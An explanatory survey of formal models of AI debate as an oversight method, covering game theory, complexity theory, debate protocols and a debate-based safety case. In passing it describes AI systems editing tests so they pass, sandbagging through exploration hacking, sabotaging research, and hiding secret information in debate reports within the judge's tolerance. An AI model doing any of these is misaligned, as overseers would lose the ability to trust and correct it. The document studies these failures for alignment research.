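# Formal models of AI debate as a method of overseeing AI systems

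## What AI debate is for, and what a formal model adds

AI debate is a proposed method for training and checking AI systems whose work people cannot evaluate directly. One AI, the proposer, gives an answer and defends it. A second AI, the critic, is rewarded for defeating that answer. A judge weaker than both, usually a person, follows the exchange and decides who won, and the verdict determines both debaters' rewards. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea. Researchers have since modeled debate mathematically, mostly as a game between computer programs, to study which rules let the honest side win. Papers often call the debaters Alice and Bob, or prover and estimator, but their roles are usually those of proposer and critic.

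### The oversight problem

Much AI training uses reward. The system produces an output, the output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In Go the rules supply the score, and for a program with a good set of tests a script can. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, pointed to tasks where neither a script nor a person can supply it, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One could wait some years and score an economic policy by the growth that followed, but a system learns very slowly from feedback like that. Developers may instead use a quick proxy such as user satisfaction, but a system that optimizes strongly for that proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

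This already happens in a small way. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that AI systems in slightly misconfigured coding environments often edit the tests so that they always pass. Some of those systems then behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to code. The paper also describes a case that no test suite would cover, in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent's instructions will probably not forbid it to compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then write the paper around the most surprising one. An expert who reads only the finished paper could easily miss this.

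Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can perform some tasks, and the AI can learn these by imitation. A person cannot perform others but can recognise when they go well, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assume that for many tasks evaluating is easier than producing. They concede that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, unless the user also asks for an explanation. Even with an explanation, some answers have a flaw too subtle for the person to find. A second AI could point out the flaw, but its objection may be mistaken, so somebody has to be able to answer it, and somebody else to answer that, which eventually produces a debate.

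Two related proposals address the same problem. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by combining a model's answers to easier sub-questions, and a model then trains on the result. In recursive reward modelling, agents trained with a reward model help the person evaluate the next, more capable agent.

### A debate about a code change

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give an example from software in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The proposer writes a large change to a program, which a human expert would need a long time to review line by line. The critic reviews it instead and claims that one function returns a wrong value on one input. The proposer traces the function through on that input and argues that the value is correct. The critic then disputes one step of the trace, denying that a library function (ready-made code from elsewhere) behaves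 as the proposer claims. The proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production system, the one real users depend on, runs a different version from the one documented.

At this point the judge can look up the version number. The judge has not read the code change and does not need to understand it.

A version number alone is poor evidence about thousands of lines of code. It is stronger evidence here because the critic, who had every incentive to attack the weakest spot, chose this one and did not dispute the rest. Irving and colleagues make the same point with Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but if a second copy of the program plays the best replies it can find until the game ends, the novice can count the score.

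So debate depends heavily on the critic's ability to find flaws. If the code has a bug that the critic cannot find, the critic will attack a correct function, the judge will look up a fact that favours the proposer, and the bad code will earn the reward. Irving and colleagues conjectured that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and added that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Mathematics can show under which rules and assumptions the conjecture holds, but not whether it holds for real people and real AI systems.

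### What a formal model specifies, and what it buys

A formal model of debate specifies the players, their computing power, the moves they may make, what each of them can see, and the reward for each outcome. For example, it specifies whether the critic may attack two functions at once and whether the proposer may change its account halfway through. It also defines the right answer independently of the debate. Without that definition, the claim that the honest side wins would be meaningless, because we would know only which side the judge preferred.

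These choices can affect how often the honest side wins. Irving and colleagues ran an experiment in which two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, one for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only four pixels that the debaters picked. With the same judge and images, the honest program won 59.7% of the games on average when the other program could adapt its answer during play, and 85.2% when the other program had to name its false digit at the start.

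A formal model makes claims about debate precise enough to prove. For example, it can turn the hope that debate saves human effort into a limit on how much the judge must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of N logic gates computes the answer, some debate lets the judge decide correctly after reading at most log₂ N + 3 bits. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23 bits. A computer can check some of these proofs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) includes a version of one of its main theorems written for the proof checker Lean.

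Formal claims about debate can be wrong, but their errors can be identified and corrected more precisely than those in an informal argument that debate works. For example, the main theorem in an early version of the prover-estimator paper contained an error caused by the paper's definition of a stable argument, which is roughly one that small mistakes in its parts do not overturn. The definition used conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and repaired it with a definition that uses the separate probability of error in each part.

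A formal model also lets researchers compare protocols. Li and colleagues prove that, on the class of problems they study, no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions can do substantially better than theirs. A substantially better protocol for these problems would have to use human judgement in some other way.

### Some game theory, with light bulbs

Suppose a box holds three light bulbs, one of them dead. The proposer packs the box, choosing the slot for the dead bulb, and then claims that all three work. The critic, which did not see the packing, points at one slot, and the judge tests only that bulb. The proposer wins if the bulb lights up, and the critic wins if it doesn't. The winner gains a point and the loser loses one.

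A strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation that can arise. Each player here has three simple strategies, one for each slot, and can also choose among them by rolling a die. In a real debate, a strategy must include a reply to every message the opponent might send. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues wanted this property for debate because if both debaters could earn a reward for seeming honest, they might agree on a consistent pair of lies.

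If the proposer puts the dead bulb in a random slot, the critic finds it one time in three, wherever it points. If the critic points at random, it also succeeds one time in three, however the proposer packs. When both choose at random, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, which makes the pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. The proposer's average score is then 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. This is called the value of the game, because the proposer can guarantee itself at least this much on average and the critic can hold it to no more. This is a bad result for oversight, because a false claim earns a positive average score even when both sides play as well as they can. Oversight needs a debate with an equilibrium in which the proposer tells the truth.

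Now give the critic a bulb tester. It can test all three bulbs and point at the dead one, and it wins wherever the proposer put it. The debate literature calls this a dominant strategy, an honest way of playing that secures its guarantee whatever the opponent does. (Textbooks define the term as a strategy that is a best reply to everything the opponent might do, and a strategy that always wins qualifies.)

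If the tester is removed again, but the proposer must commit to a slot and the critic can find out which, perhaps by watching it pack a hundred boxes the same way, the critic wins again. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first, anticipating the other's best response, and the other then plays that response. The critic's success now depends on knowing this particular proposer, because pointing at slot two beats a proposer that always uses slot two but fails against one that prefers slot three. A proposer that could commit to choosing its slot by rolling a die would recover its 1/3. Li and colleagues regard a Stackelberg guarantee as much weaker than a dominant-strategy guarantee, and they expect training to reach dominant strategies more reliably.

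### Some complexity theory

Bulb testers stand for computing power, which is measured in computational complexity theory. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a machine can carry out. It runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*. For *n* = 50, an algorithm that takes *n*² steps needs 2,500 of them, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a quadrillion. Theorists use "polynomial time" as a rough stand-in for "feasible", and most formal models of debate make the judge a polynomial-time algorithm.

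P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm answers, for instance whether a list of names is in alphabetical order. NP is the class of questions where every "yes" has a short proof that such an algorithm can check. An example is whether some of forty given integers add up to zero. Trying every selection takes about a trillion sums, but checking a given selection takes only one. PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical one is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. An algorithm can play through every possible continuation, one after another, and reuse the same memory each time. P is contained in NP, which is contained in PSPACE.

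Irving and colleagues matched P to tasks people can do, NP to tasks whose results people can judge, and PSPACE to what a polynomial-time judge can decide by watching a debate between perfect players. They call this only an analogy and do not expect trainable AI systems to reach all of PSPACE. Conversely, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that one can treat any two-player zero-sum game as a debate about who wins it, though few practical problems come in that form.

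### Human judgement as an oracle

Unlike alphabetical order, whether a contract clause protects the client has no mathematical definition. Mistakes can be expensive. According to the doubly-efficient debate paper, misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Theorists handle such questions with an oracle, a box that answers a yes-or-no question in a single step and whose workings cannot be inspected. A judgement oracle stands for human judgement. To check a contract, an ordinary algorithm goes through the document and asks the oracle about one passage after another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the oracle also cover other outside feedback, such as search results or camera readings. In one version of their model, it can answer the same question differently on different occasions, as people do.

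In that model, the debaters and the judge can all query the oracle. When a debater does so, it is predicting what a person would say from what it has learned, but an actual person must answer the judge's queries. The human labour in training is therefore measured by the number of queries the judge makes, which under the paper's assumptions stays constant however long the contract gets.

Complexity theory has theorems showing that a weak checker can verify the work of a single, far more powerful prover, but some of the most important ones fail when the computation consults a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recover efficient checking by making two provers compete, which is a reason to include a critic rather than rely on a single prover.

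A less technical drawback is that these models define the right answer as whatever follows from the oracle's replies. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge an argument by whether they already like its conclusion. If the oracle has that bias, a protocol can reward the biased answer even though every theorem about it holds.

### Ancestors

The mathematics is much older than its application to AI. In 1981 Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation*, studied a machine whose computation can branch in two ways. At an existential step the machine succeeds if at least one branch does, and at a universal step only if all of them do. Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2006) describes this as a game: one player picks the branch at existential steps, an opponent picks at universal steps, and the machine accepts when the first player has a winning strategy. For example, if the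 statement is "there is an x such that, for every y, x or y is true", the first player wins by setting x to true. If it is "there is an x such that, for every y, x equals y", the opponent wins by setting y to the opposite of x. Chandra and colleagues proved that such machines, running in polynomial time, decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, restates the result with two players of unlimited power who argue opposite sides before a polynomial-time referee, which is very close to AI debate.

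Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) had already used the word "debate" in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*. They imagined a voter who has time to hear only small parts of a debate between two candidates. They proved that, for any problem in PSPACE, the debate can be formatted so that the voter can identify the winner with high probability from a fixed number of its bits, chosen at random.

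In all of these models the players see each other's moves, which affects what the judge can decide. Feige and Kilian's *Making Games Short* (1997) studies competing provers who exchange private messages with the judge, a model that Kol and Raz trace back to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (2014). With one round of private messages, the judge can decide the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, the judge can decide the problems in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which contains PSPACE.

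Irving and colleagues proposed using a human judge and training the debaters by having an AI debate itself. They kept the old assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. Doubly-efficient debate, introduced in 2023, dropped this assumption for the honest debater, who can win with a polynomial amount of computation even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

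## What a debate protocol consists of and what has to be proved about it

A debate protocol consists of the strategies open to each debater and a rule that turns their exchange into a score. The prover-estimator paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues defines it, for questions of a given length, as a finite set of strategies for the proposer, a finite set for the critic, and a verifier. A strategy is a function that takes the question and the messages so far and returns the next message. The verifier, which represents both the judge and the rules of the debate, is a polynomial-time algorithm that reads the transcript (the full record of the messages), may query the judgement oracle, and outputs a number between −1 and 1. In an experiment with language models, each strategy set might contain all models of a certain architecture and size. The verifier might be the prompts and software that run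 the debate, with a person answering the oracle queries.

To get a game out of a protocol, we also need a set of yes-or-no questions with right answers, and a probability distribution over them, which the papers call μ. If the question is about the code change described earlier, one play of the game goes like this:

1. Chance draws a question from μ: is this code change correct?
2. The proposer claims an answer, here "yes".
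3. The debaters exchange messages. Each message can depend on the question and on what both sides have sent before.
4. The verifier reads the transcript, queries the oracle about the library's version number, and outputs a payoff, say −1.
5. The proposer receives −1 and the critic receives the opposite, +1.

The payoff is defined without reference to the right answer, because the verifier does not know it. The right answer is needed only to prove that the protocol works. For Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this means proving that in every equilibrium of the game, the proposer answers almost all questions drawn from μ correctly.

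The definition itself admits plenty of useless protocols. A verifier that ignores the transcript and always outputs 0 satisfies it.

### The properties to prove

The table lists six properties that a theorem about a good protocol should establish, each with an example of a protocol that lacks it. Some examples use a decomposition tree, in which a claim is split into sub-claims, which are split in turn until each leaf is a question the judge can answer.

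| Property | What has to hold | A protocol that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | If the proposer's answer is right, an honest proposer can win against any critic, with a stated probability | A judge who always rules for the critic |
| Soundness | If the proposer's answer is wrong, an honest critic can defeat it, with a stated probability | Simple recursive debate between debaters with limited computing power |
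| Low cost to the judge | The number of oracle queries grows slowly with the size of the task, or not at all | Asking the judge about every leaf of the decomposition tree |
| Affordable honesty | An honest debater needs little more computing power than the task itself, or than a dishonest opponent | The original 2018 protocol |
| Worst-case validity | The guarantee holds for every single question | Prover-estimator debate, whose soundness holds on average over μ |
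| Dominant honest strategy | One honest strategy secures the guarantee against every opponent | Prover-estimator debate, where the critic's strategy depends on the proposer |

(Models of debate as a game tree use a related notion, truth promotion, which is roughly whether optimal play leads to accurate answers.)

In the doubly-efficient debate paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define completeness and soundness by bounding the proposer's probability of winning. Completeness requires an honest proposer to win with probability at least *c*, which is above one half, when the right answer is "yes". Soundness requires a dishonest proposer to win with probability at most *s*, which is below one half, when the right answer is "no". The gap between *c* and *s* matters more than their exact values, because one can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. If *c* is 2/3 and *s* is 1/3, the majority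 of 101 debates is wrong less than one time in a thousand. This relies on the model's assumption that the oracle's answers vary independently. Repeating the debate would do little to correct a prejudice that every judge shares.

A judge who always rules for the critic is sound, because no false claim is accepted, but this judge also rejects every true claim. Prover-estimator debate has a much milder form of this defect. It rejects a true claim if the proposer can find only arguments for it that small errors in their parts could overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

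Simple recursive debate can let a false claim pass, which is the more dangerous kind of failure. Suppose the proposer splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, the critic picks one to dispute, the proposer splits that one into ten more, and after three rounds a person checks the sub-claim that remains. If there is one false sub-claim at each level and the critic cannot tell which it is, a critic choosing at random will reach the last false sub-claim one time in a thousand. Honesty still has a slightly higher expected reward than lying, but the critic would catch the lie in only about one of every thousand training debates. A useful soundness theorem therefore has to show how much higher the expected reward for honesty is.

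Prover-estimator debate assigns graded payoffs instead of declaring a winner, so its theorem concerns average payoffs. An honest proposer with suitable arguments averages at least some threshold *v*. A proposer that is right on a fraction *p* of the questions averages at most *p* × *v* + η against a suitable critic, where η is an error term that the critic can shrink by using more computing power. The average payoff is therefore a rough measure of honesty. For example, if *v* is 0.01, η is 0.0003, and the trained proposer averages 0.0098, then *p* is at least (0.0098 − 0.0003)/0.01, or 95%.

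The calculation works only if the critic plays close to its best reply. If the critic finds the flaws but doesn't report them, a dishonest proposer will get the same high score.

### Who pays for the debate

A protocol can be complete and sound and still require too much work from the judge. If each claim is split into ten sub-claims at each of six levels, a judge who checks every claim at the bottom level has to answer a million questions. Even in doubly-efficient debate, the constant number of queries can be very large, because "constant" only means that the number doesn't grow with the task.

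The debaters' effort also matters, because two equally capable models are badly matched if lying takes little work and refuting lies takes a lot. In the 2018 protocol, the honest debater may have to simulate a computation for exponentially many steps. Doubly-efficient debate cuts this to polynomially many. Another remedy is to measure the critic's effort relative to the proposer's, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues do for prover-estimator debate. Their bound on the critic's effort contains a factor of 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of sub-claims per step. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so the proposer has to split each claim into only a few parts at a time.

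### On average, or every time

A protocol with an average-case guarantee might still reward the wrong answer to every question on a given topic, if that topic makes up a small enough share of the question distribution μ. The equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate states that, under its assumptions, the proposer is right on more than 1 − 5ε of the questions. If ε is 1%, this bound is 95%, so the proposer could be wrong on every tax law question if those made up 4% of μ. The guarantee also applies only to questions drawn from μ. The 95% bound would therefore not be a reliable guide to accuracy at an accounting firm, where far more of the questions would concern tax law.

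Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. For the same class of problems, Li and colleagues have since found a protocol whose guarantee holds on each question.

### Why the order of moves matters

The same two protocols have different types of equilibrium. With a dominant strategy, one honest critic works against *every* dishonest proposer. This also provides the Stackelberg guarantee, which requires only that each dishonest proposer have *some* critic that beats it. The Stackelberg guarantee does not imply a dominant strategy, as in the light bulb example once the critic had to know one particular proposer's habits.

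The proposer keeps changing during training, so a critic that has learned to beat an earlier version may be useless against the current one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the critic several times for each update to the proposer, so that the critic stays close to its best reply to the current proposer.

Their soundness proof shows that a reasonably small critic exists, but it doesn't give developers a practical way to find one. The proof builds the critic by an optimization procedure that starts from one fixed proposer and needs the right answers at every step. Finding those answers could take exponential computing power, so nobody can run the procedure, and training has to find the critic some other way.

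In the protocol of Li and colleagues, by contrast, the honest critic follows a fixed procedure. It works out how strongly each sub-claim bears on the main claim and picks one at random with matching probabilities. It doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, so in principle a developer could program it instead of training it, at least where the rule for combining sub-claims is explicit enough to compute with.

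### From a theorem to a safety case

A theorem about a game is still some way from a claim that an AI system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, tried to lay out the steps in between. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their setting is an AI agent that does AI research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The danger they examine most closely is sabotage, such as faked experimental results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

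1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent's answers are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays small during deployment.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

A debate theorem helps with only parts of claims 1 and 2. For claim 1, it can prove that some debaters with realistic computing power play at equilibrium, but not that training will find them. Buhl and colleagues can offer only weak evidence that it will. They cite efficient algorithms for solving Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table. Debates between language models are far larger. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) also find cases where adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a judge.

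For claim 2, Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary computation that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and shows every branch to a simulated human judge. A theorem can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this computation with a tiny fraction of the computation, but not that those answers are true. Some good research decisions rest on taste that nobody can spell out as a deductive argument. A debater might also change a word's meaning from one sub-claim to the next, and a judge who sees only a leaf of the tree would not notice. Judges also make errors of their own, and systematic errors won't average out over the course of training as random ones should.

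The sketch also relies on assumptions that no debate theorem establishes. The most demanding is a guarantee against exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain high-reward moves so that training never reinforces them. For example, a critic might never raise an objection that it wants to keep from people. The proposer's payoff would then make it look honest, as in the earlier case of the silent critic. One proposed check on the proposer is to freeze it, train the critic further, and see whether the proposer's reward falls. If it doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that the proposer was not holding back. Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to get robust guarantees against exploration hacking.

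When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, posted a version of the sketch on a forum, one commenter argued that this assumption contains most of the original problem. An AI might know a password that people could check but could never guess. Training by trial and error would not find the password either, so a model that withheld it would show no sign of passing up reward. To rule this out, the developer would need an AI that volunteers anything it knows that people can verify, and the commenter doubted that building one is much easier than aligning the AI. I find no answer to this in the sketch's list of early ideas, though a weaker guarantee might be enough for models of moderate ability.

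For claim 3, the sketch relies on online training. Other AI debaters challenge the agent's answers and actions throughout deployment, and the developer keeps retraining the agent on the verdicts. This partly makes up for having only an average-case guarantee, because the training distribution changes as the questions do.

Claim 4 requires a setting that tolerates some errors. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, then estimate how many errors there will be. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and has an error rate of 0.2%, the expected number of bad actions is two, and sabotage that takes twenty is very unlikely. This estimate fails if the errors cluster. An error rate averaged over many runs is compatible with one rare run in which nearly every action is bad, and runs that coordinate could spread a single act of sabotage among them. In the forum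 discussion, a coauthor agreed that claim 4 is the weakest part of the sketch, particularly because the AI might talk people out of the precautions or tamper with the online training. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument this way.

### Correct verdicts that disclose too much

All six properties concern whether the verdict is right and what resources are needed to reach it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can satisfy all six and still use the transcript for its own purposes. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the bridge is in fact unsafe. Of the many true statements that support this, the proposer can choose the ones that suggest neglected maintenance. The judge then reaches the right verdict about the bridge but also forms a view about who is to blame, which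 was not the question being debated.

The model gives each debater a task objective, which is to win the debate, and a latent objective, which can be any other effect of the exchange. The debater pursues the latent objective only as far as its chance of winning stays above some acceptable level. The test case is the disclosure of a hidden fact *Q*, measured by mutual information, which is the number of bits by which seeing the debate reduces the judge's uncertainty about *Q*.

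This can happen without any inaccuracy. For example, a program might search a list with 40 marked entries, 30 of which are in the first half if *Q* is 0 and in the second half if *Q* is 1. The program tries entries at random and returns the first marked one it finds. Its answer is always correct, and guessing *Q* from the half the answer is in will be right three times out of four. A program that has access to some other secret can deliberately send it by searching one half of the list more often than the other, and its answers will still all be correct.

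The main theorems concern a version of doubly-efficient debate in which human judgement can vary. The two sides go through a computation one bit at a time. The proposer reports the probability that the next bit is 1, and a random draw with that probability then fixes the bit. The critic can stop the debate and challenge a report, and the judge then checks it by sampling the oracle. Because sampling gives only an estimate, the protocol has to tolerate small discrepancies. Holland and colleagues let the proposer hide its message within this tolerance by shifting every report slightly up if *Q* is +1 and slightly down if it is −1.

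For computations that are not very sensitive to errors in single steps, the permitted shift is just under 1/2400, so the proposer can report 50.04% instead of 50%. Its chance of winning then stays within 1.5 percentage points of the honest value. The disclosure grows at least in proportion to Δ² × *T*, where Δ is the shift and *T* the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share of what there was to learn about *Q*. With a shift this small, disclosing most of one bit takes on the order of millions of steps. Because the disclosure is so slow and the reports are, strictly speaking, slightly inaccurate, the paper's title fits the list example better than the theorem. But the protocol counts these reports as accurate, and a long computation has millions of steps.

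As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the critic challenge the average error over the last *W* steps as well as the error in a single step. Averaging mostly cancels random errors but preserves a steady shift. With a long enough window, an honest proposer still wins at least 60% of the debates in which it is right, while one that shifts its reports by a detectable amount wins less than 1%.

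By the paper's formulas, the judge needs about 20 million oracle samples to check one step even in the least sensitive case, which shows how large a constant can be. Catching a shift of 1/2400 takes a window of 256 steps and about 11 billion samples. The check also detects only a steady drift. A proposer could shift its reports up on odd steps and down on even ones when *Q* is +1, and do the reverse when it is −1. The average error would then be close to zero, but a reader who knew the pattern could still recover *Q*. Holland and colleagues claim protection only against the strategy they studied.

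A protocol would therefore need a seventh property, a limit on what the transcript reveals beyond the verdict. The limit cannot be zero, because even the innocent search program reveals something. A more workable requirement might be that no winning strategy reveals more than some reference strategy does, such as choosing at random among the correct answers. Pfau and Irving's *Unexploitable search* (2025) addresses the same problem through incentives. It considers tasks with many correct solutions, such as coding and research advice, where a misaligned system could exploit its freedom to choose among them over time. It proposes a zero-sum game in which the system does not exploit that freedom at equilibrium.

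## Debate as a game tree

In the definition above, a strategy is a single function that covers every exchange the debaters could have. A game tree lays those exchanges out move by move. Each fork is a debater's turn, each branch is something it could say there, and each end point has a payoff. Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey model debate this way in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, and ask in which debates the most persuasive answer is also the accurate one. Each debater in their model is both proposer and critic, giving its own answer and attacking the other's.

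### Worlds, answers and arguments

Suppose someone asks which restaurant to go to tonight. Kovařík and Carey first describe the environment, meaning what the designer of the debate cannot change. It contains a set of possible worlds (all the ways the restaurants and the diner's tastes could be), a prior probability distribution over them, the possible questions and the possible answers. It also contains a measure of how far each answer is from the truth in each world, which here is how dissatisfied the diner would be. The last component is a set of experiments, which are checks that take little effort and narrow down which world is actual, such as comparing two menus.

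The designer of the debate chooses the question, the legal answers, the language, which arguments a debater may make at each point, when the debate ends, which experiment the judge runs, and the payoffs. Software can enforce only some of these rules. For example, it can stop a debater from repeating a sentence, but only a judge can stop the debater from making the same point in other words.

First, a world is drawn at random, and both debaters see it. They choose their answers simultaneously (the answering phase) and then take turns arguing (the argumentation phase). The judge runs one experiment, and the debaters receive opposite payoffs between −1 and 1. The outcome is the answer of the debater with the higher payoff, and the debate's error is the distance between that answer and the truth.

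In the argumentation phase, as in chess, the players take turns and see everything, so one can solve the game backwards from the end. Suppose the first speaker can open with the price or the food. If it opens with the price, the opponent's two possible replies give the first speaker a payoff of 0.6 or −0.2. If it opens with the food, the replies give it 0.3 or 0.1. The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the first speaker, so opening with the price yields −0.2 and opening with the food yields 0.1. The first speaker therefore opens with the food, and the value of the exchange is 0.1.

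Optimal debaters get this value on average, so a single number can represent the whole argument. Calculating it for every pair of answers gives a payoff table, and in the answering phase both debaters choose their answers simultaneously using that table. Each debater knows how well it could defend its answer against each alternative.

A debate is *ε-truth-promoting* in a given world if no equilibrium can produce an outcome with an error above ε. It is ε-truth-promoting without qualification if this holds in every world that the prior allows. A weaker version limits only the average error. The definition covers every equilibrium because the debaters might reach any of them.

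### Feature debate

This framework is too general to prove much about, so Kovařík and Carey study a toy version called feature debate, based on the handwritten-digit experiment in which debaters revealed pixels. The world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of some function *f* of the features, also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no". Each debater makes one argument per round, and each argument reveals one new feature. The debate ends after N rounds, the limit of the judge's patience.

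The judge knows the prior, updates it correctly on the revealed features and calculates the expected value of *f*, called the belief B. The judge treats the features as if they had been revealed at random, although the debaters chose them to influence the judge. A debater with answer *a* scores |B − b| − |B − a| against an opponent with answer *b*. If B is 0.7 at the end of the debate, an answer of 0.8 scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 against an answer of 0.4.

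The debater with the higher answer therefore tries to raise the belief, and the other tries to lower it. Let x₁ and x₂ be the first speaker's arguments in a two-round debate, and y₁ and y₂ the second speaker's. If the debater that wants a high belief speaks first, optimal play ends at

L = max[x₁] min[y₁] max[x₂] min[y₂] B(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂).

If the debater that wants a low belief speaks first, it ends at

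H = min[x₁] max[y₁] min[x₂] max[y₂] B(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂).

max[x₁] means the speaker chooses x₁ to maximize the expression to its right, and longer debates alternate in the same way. L is never larger than H, because a debater never does worse by speaking last.

When a coin toss decides who speaks first, the optimal answers are exactly those from L to H. For example, if L is 0.4 and H is 0.6, the debaters might answer 0.5 and 0.9. If the debater who answered 0.9 speaks last, the belief ends at 0.6 and that debater scores 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. If that debater speaks first, the belief ends at 0.4 and the score is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The average loss of 0.3 equals the distance from 0.9 to the interval. The paper's proof mistakenly gives half this penalty, but the error does not affect the result. The worst error the debate can produce is the distance from the truth to the farther end of the interval.

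If the question depends on at most N features, an N-round debate is truth-promoting. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features whatever the other does, so L and H both equal the truth. With N + 1 relevant features, the error can be 1, the maximum, in the worst world, and for some questions it averages 1/2.

### Questions that feature debate gets wrong

The example is again a box of three bulbs, with two rounds of debate and a judge who thinks each bulb is as likely to work as not. A debater can use a turn to test one bulb in front of the judge or to reveal something irrelevant, such as the colour of the box.

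Suppose the question is whether all three bulbs work, and they do. The debater arguing for "yes" tests two of them, which raises the judge's belief from 1/8 to 1/2. Its opponent talks about the box, which gives the judge no evidence about the third bulb. The claim is false if that bulb is dead, so the belief stays at 1/2, and 1/2 is also the best answer for both debaters. If the bulbs come from a bad batch in which only 1% work, the belief after two successful tests is 1%. To get an error of exactly 1, Kovařík and Carey let each feature take any value between 0 and 1 and ask whether N + 1 of them all equal 1, because the judge then gives an unseen feature zero probability of being exactly 1.

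This failure is partly due to the judge's naivety. If any bulb had been dead, the opponent could have won by testing it, so its talk about the box instead is good evidence that no bulb was dead. The version number in the code-change debate was informative for the same reason. The judge in feature debate never makes this kind of inference.

If the question is instead whether the number of working bulbs is odd (the exclusive-or function), the answer is equally likely to be yes or no as long as one bulb is untested, so the belief stays at 1/2. Neither debater can test all three bulbs in two turns, and either can keep the belief at 1/2 by testing none. The only optimal answer is therefore 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2 in every world. The judge started at 1/2 and has not been misled, but the debate still fails at truth promotion, which measures only how far the outcome is from the truth.

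Exclusive-or can mislead a judge who has strong expectations. Suppose five bulbs come from the bad batch, but all of them work. The judge expects every untested bulb to be dead, so each one that lights up reverses the verdict. The judge's belief that an odd number of bulbs work starts at 5% and moves to 96%, 3%, 98% and 1% as the first four light up. Under this prior, the chance that all five work is one in ten billion, so a judge would almost never face this problem if the prior were accurate, but could face it often if the prior were wrong.

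In the last kind of failure, the dishonest debater uses distractions to take up the honest debater's turns. Suppose a used car is roadworthy if its engine and brakes are sound and it has no unrepaired recalls. The judge gives the engine and the brakes a 50% chance each of being sound. In three rounds, an honest debater could easily show that both are. But this car has had three recalls, all repaired, and the judge gives any particular recall or repair only a 1% chance. The opponent speaks first and reveals that the manufacturer recalled the airbags, which lowers the judge's probability that the car is roadworthy from about 24% to about 0.25%. The honest debater has to respond with the repair record. The same happens with the fuel pump and the seat belts, after which the honest debater has no turns left and the judge is at 25%, about where the debate began.

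The recalls raised the number of relevant features from two to eight, which is more than three rounds can cover. Kovařík and Carey also describe a more powerful version, in which a debater needs several replies to explain away one argument.

### Changing who speaks last

In the debate about the five working bulbs, the last speaker can test one more bulb or leave it, and so decides whether the judge has seen an odd or an even number light up. With two rounds, L is about 0.03 and H is about 0.96. If the debaters choose these two answers, the last speaker scores about 0.93 and the other loses the same amount.

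This suggests that we can test whether a debate is failing by running it again with the speaking order reversed and measuring how much the payoffs change. In feature debate, optimal debaters with different answers gain exactly the difference between those answers by speaking last. A large change therefore means the interval from L to H is wide. The truth cannot be close to both ends of a wide interval, so the worst-case error is at least half its width, or about 0.47 for the five bulbs.

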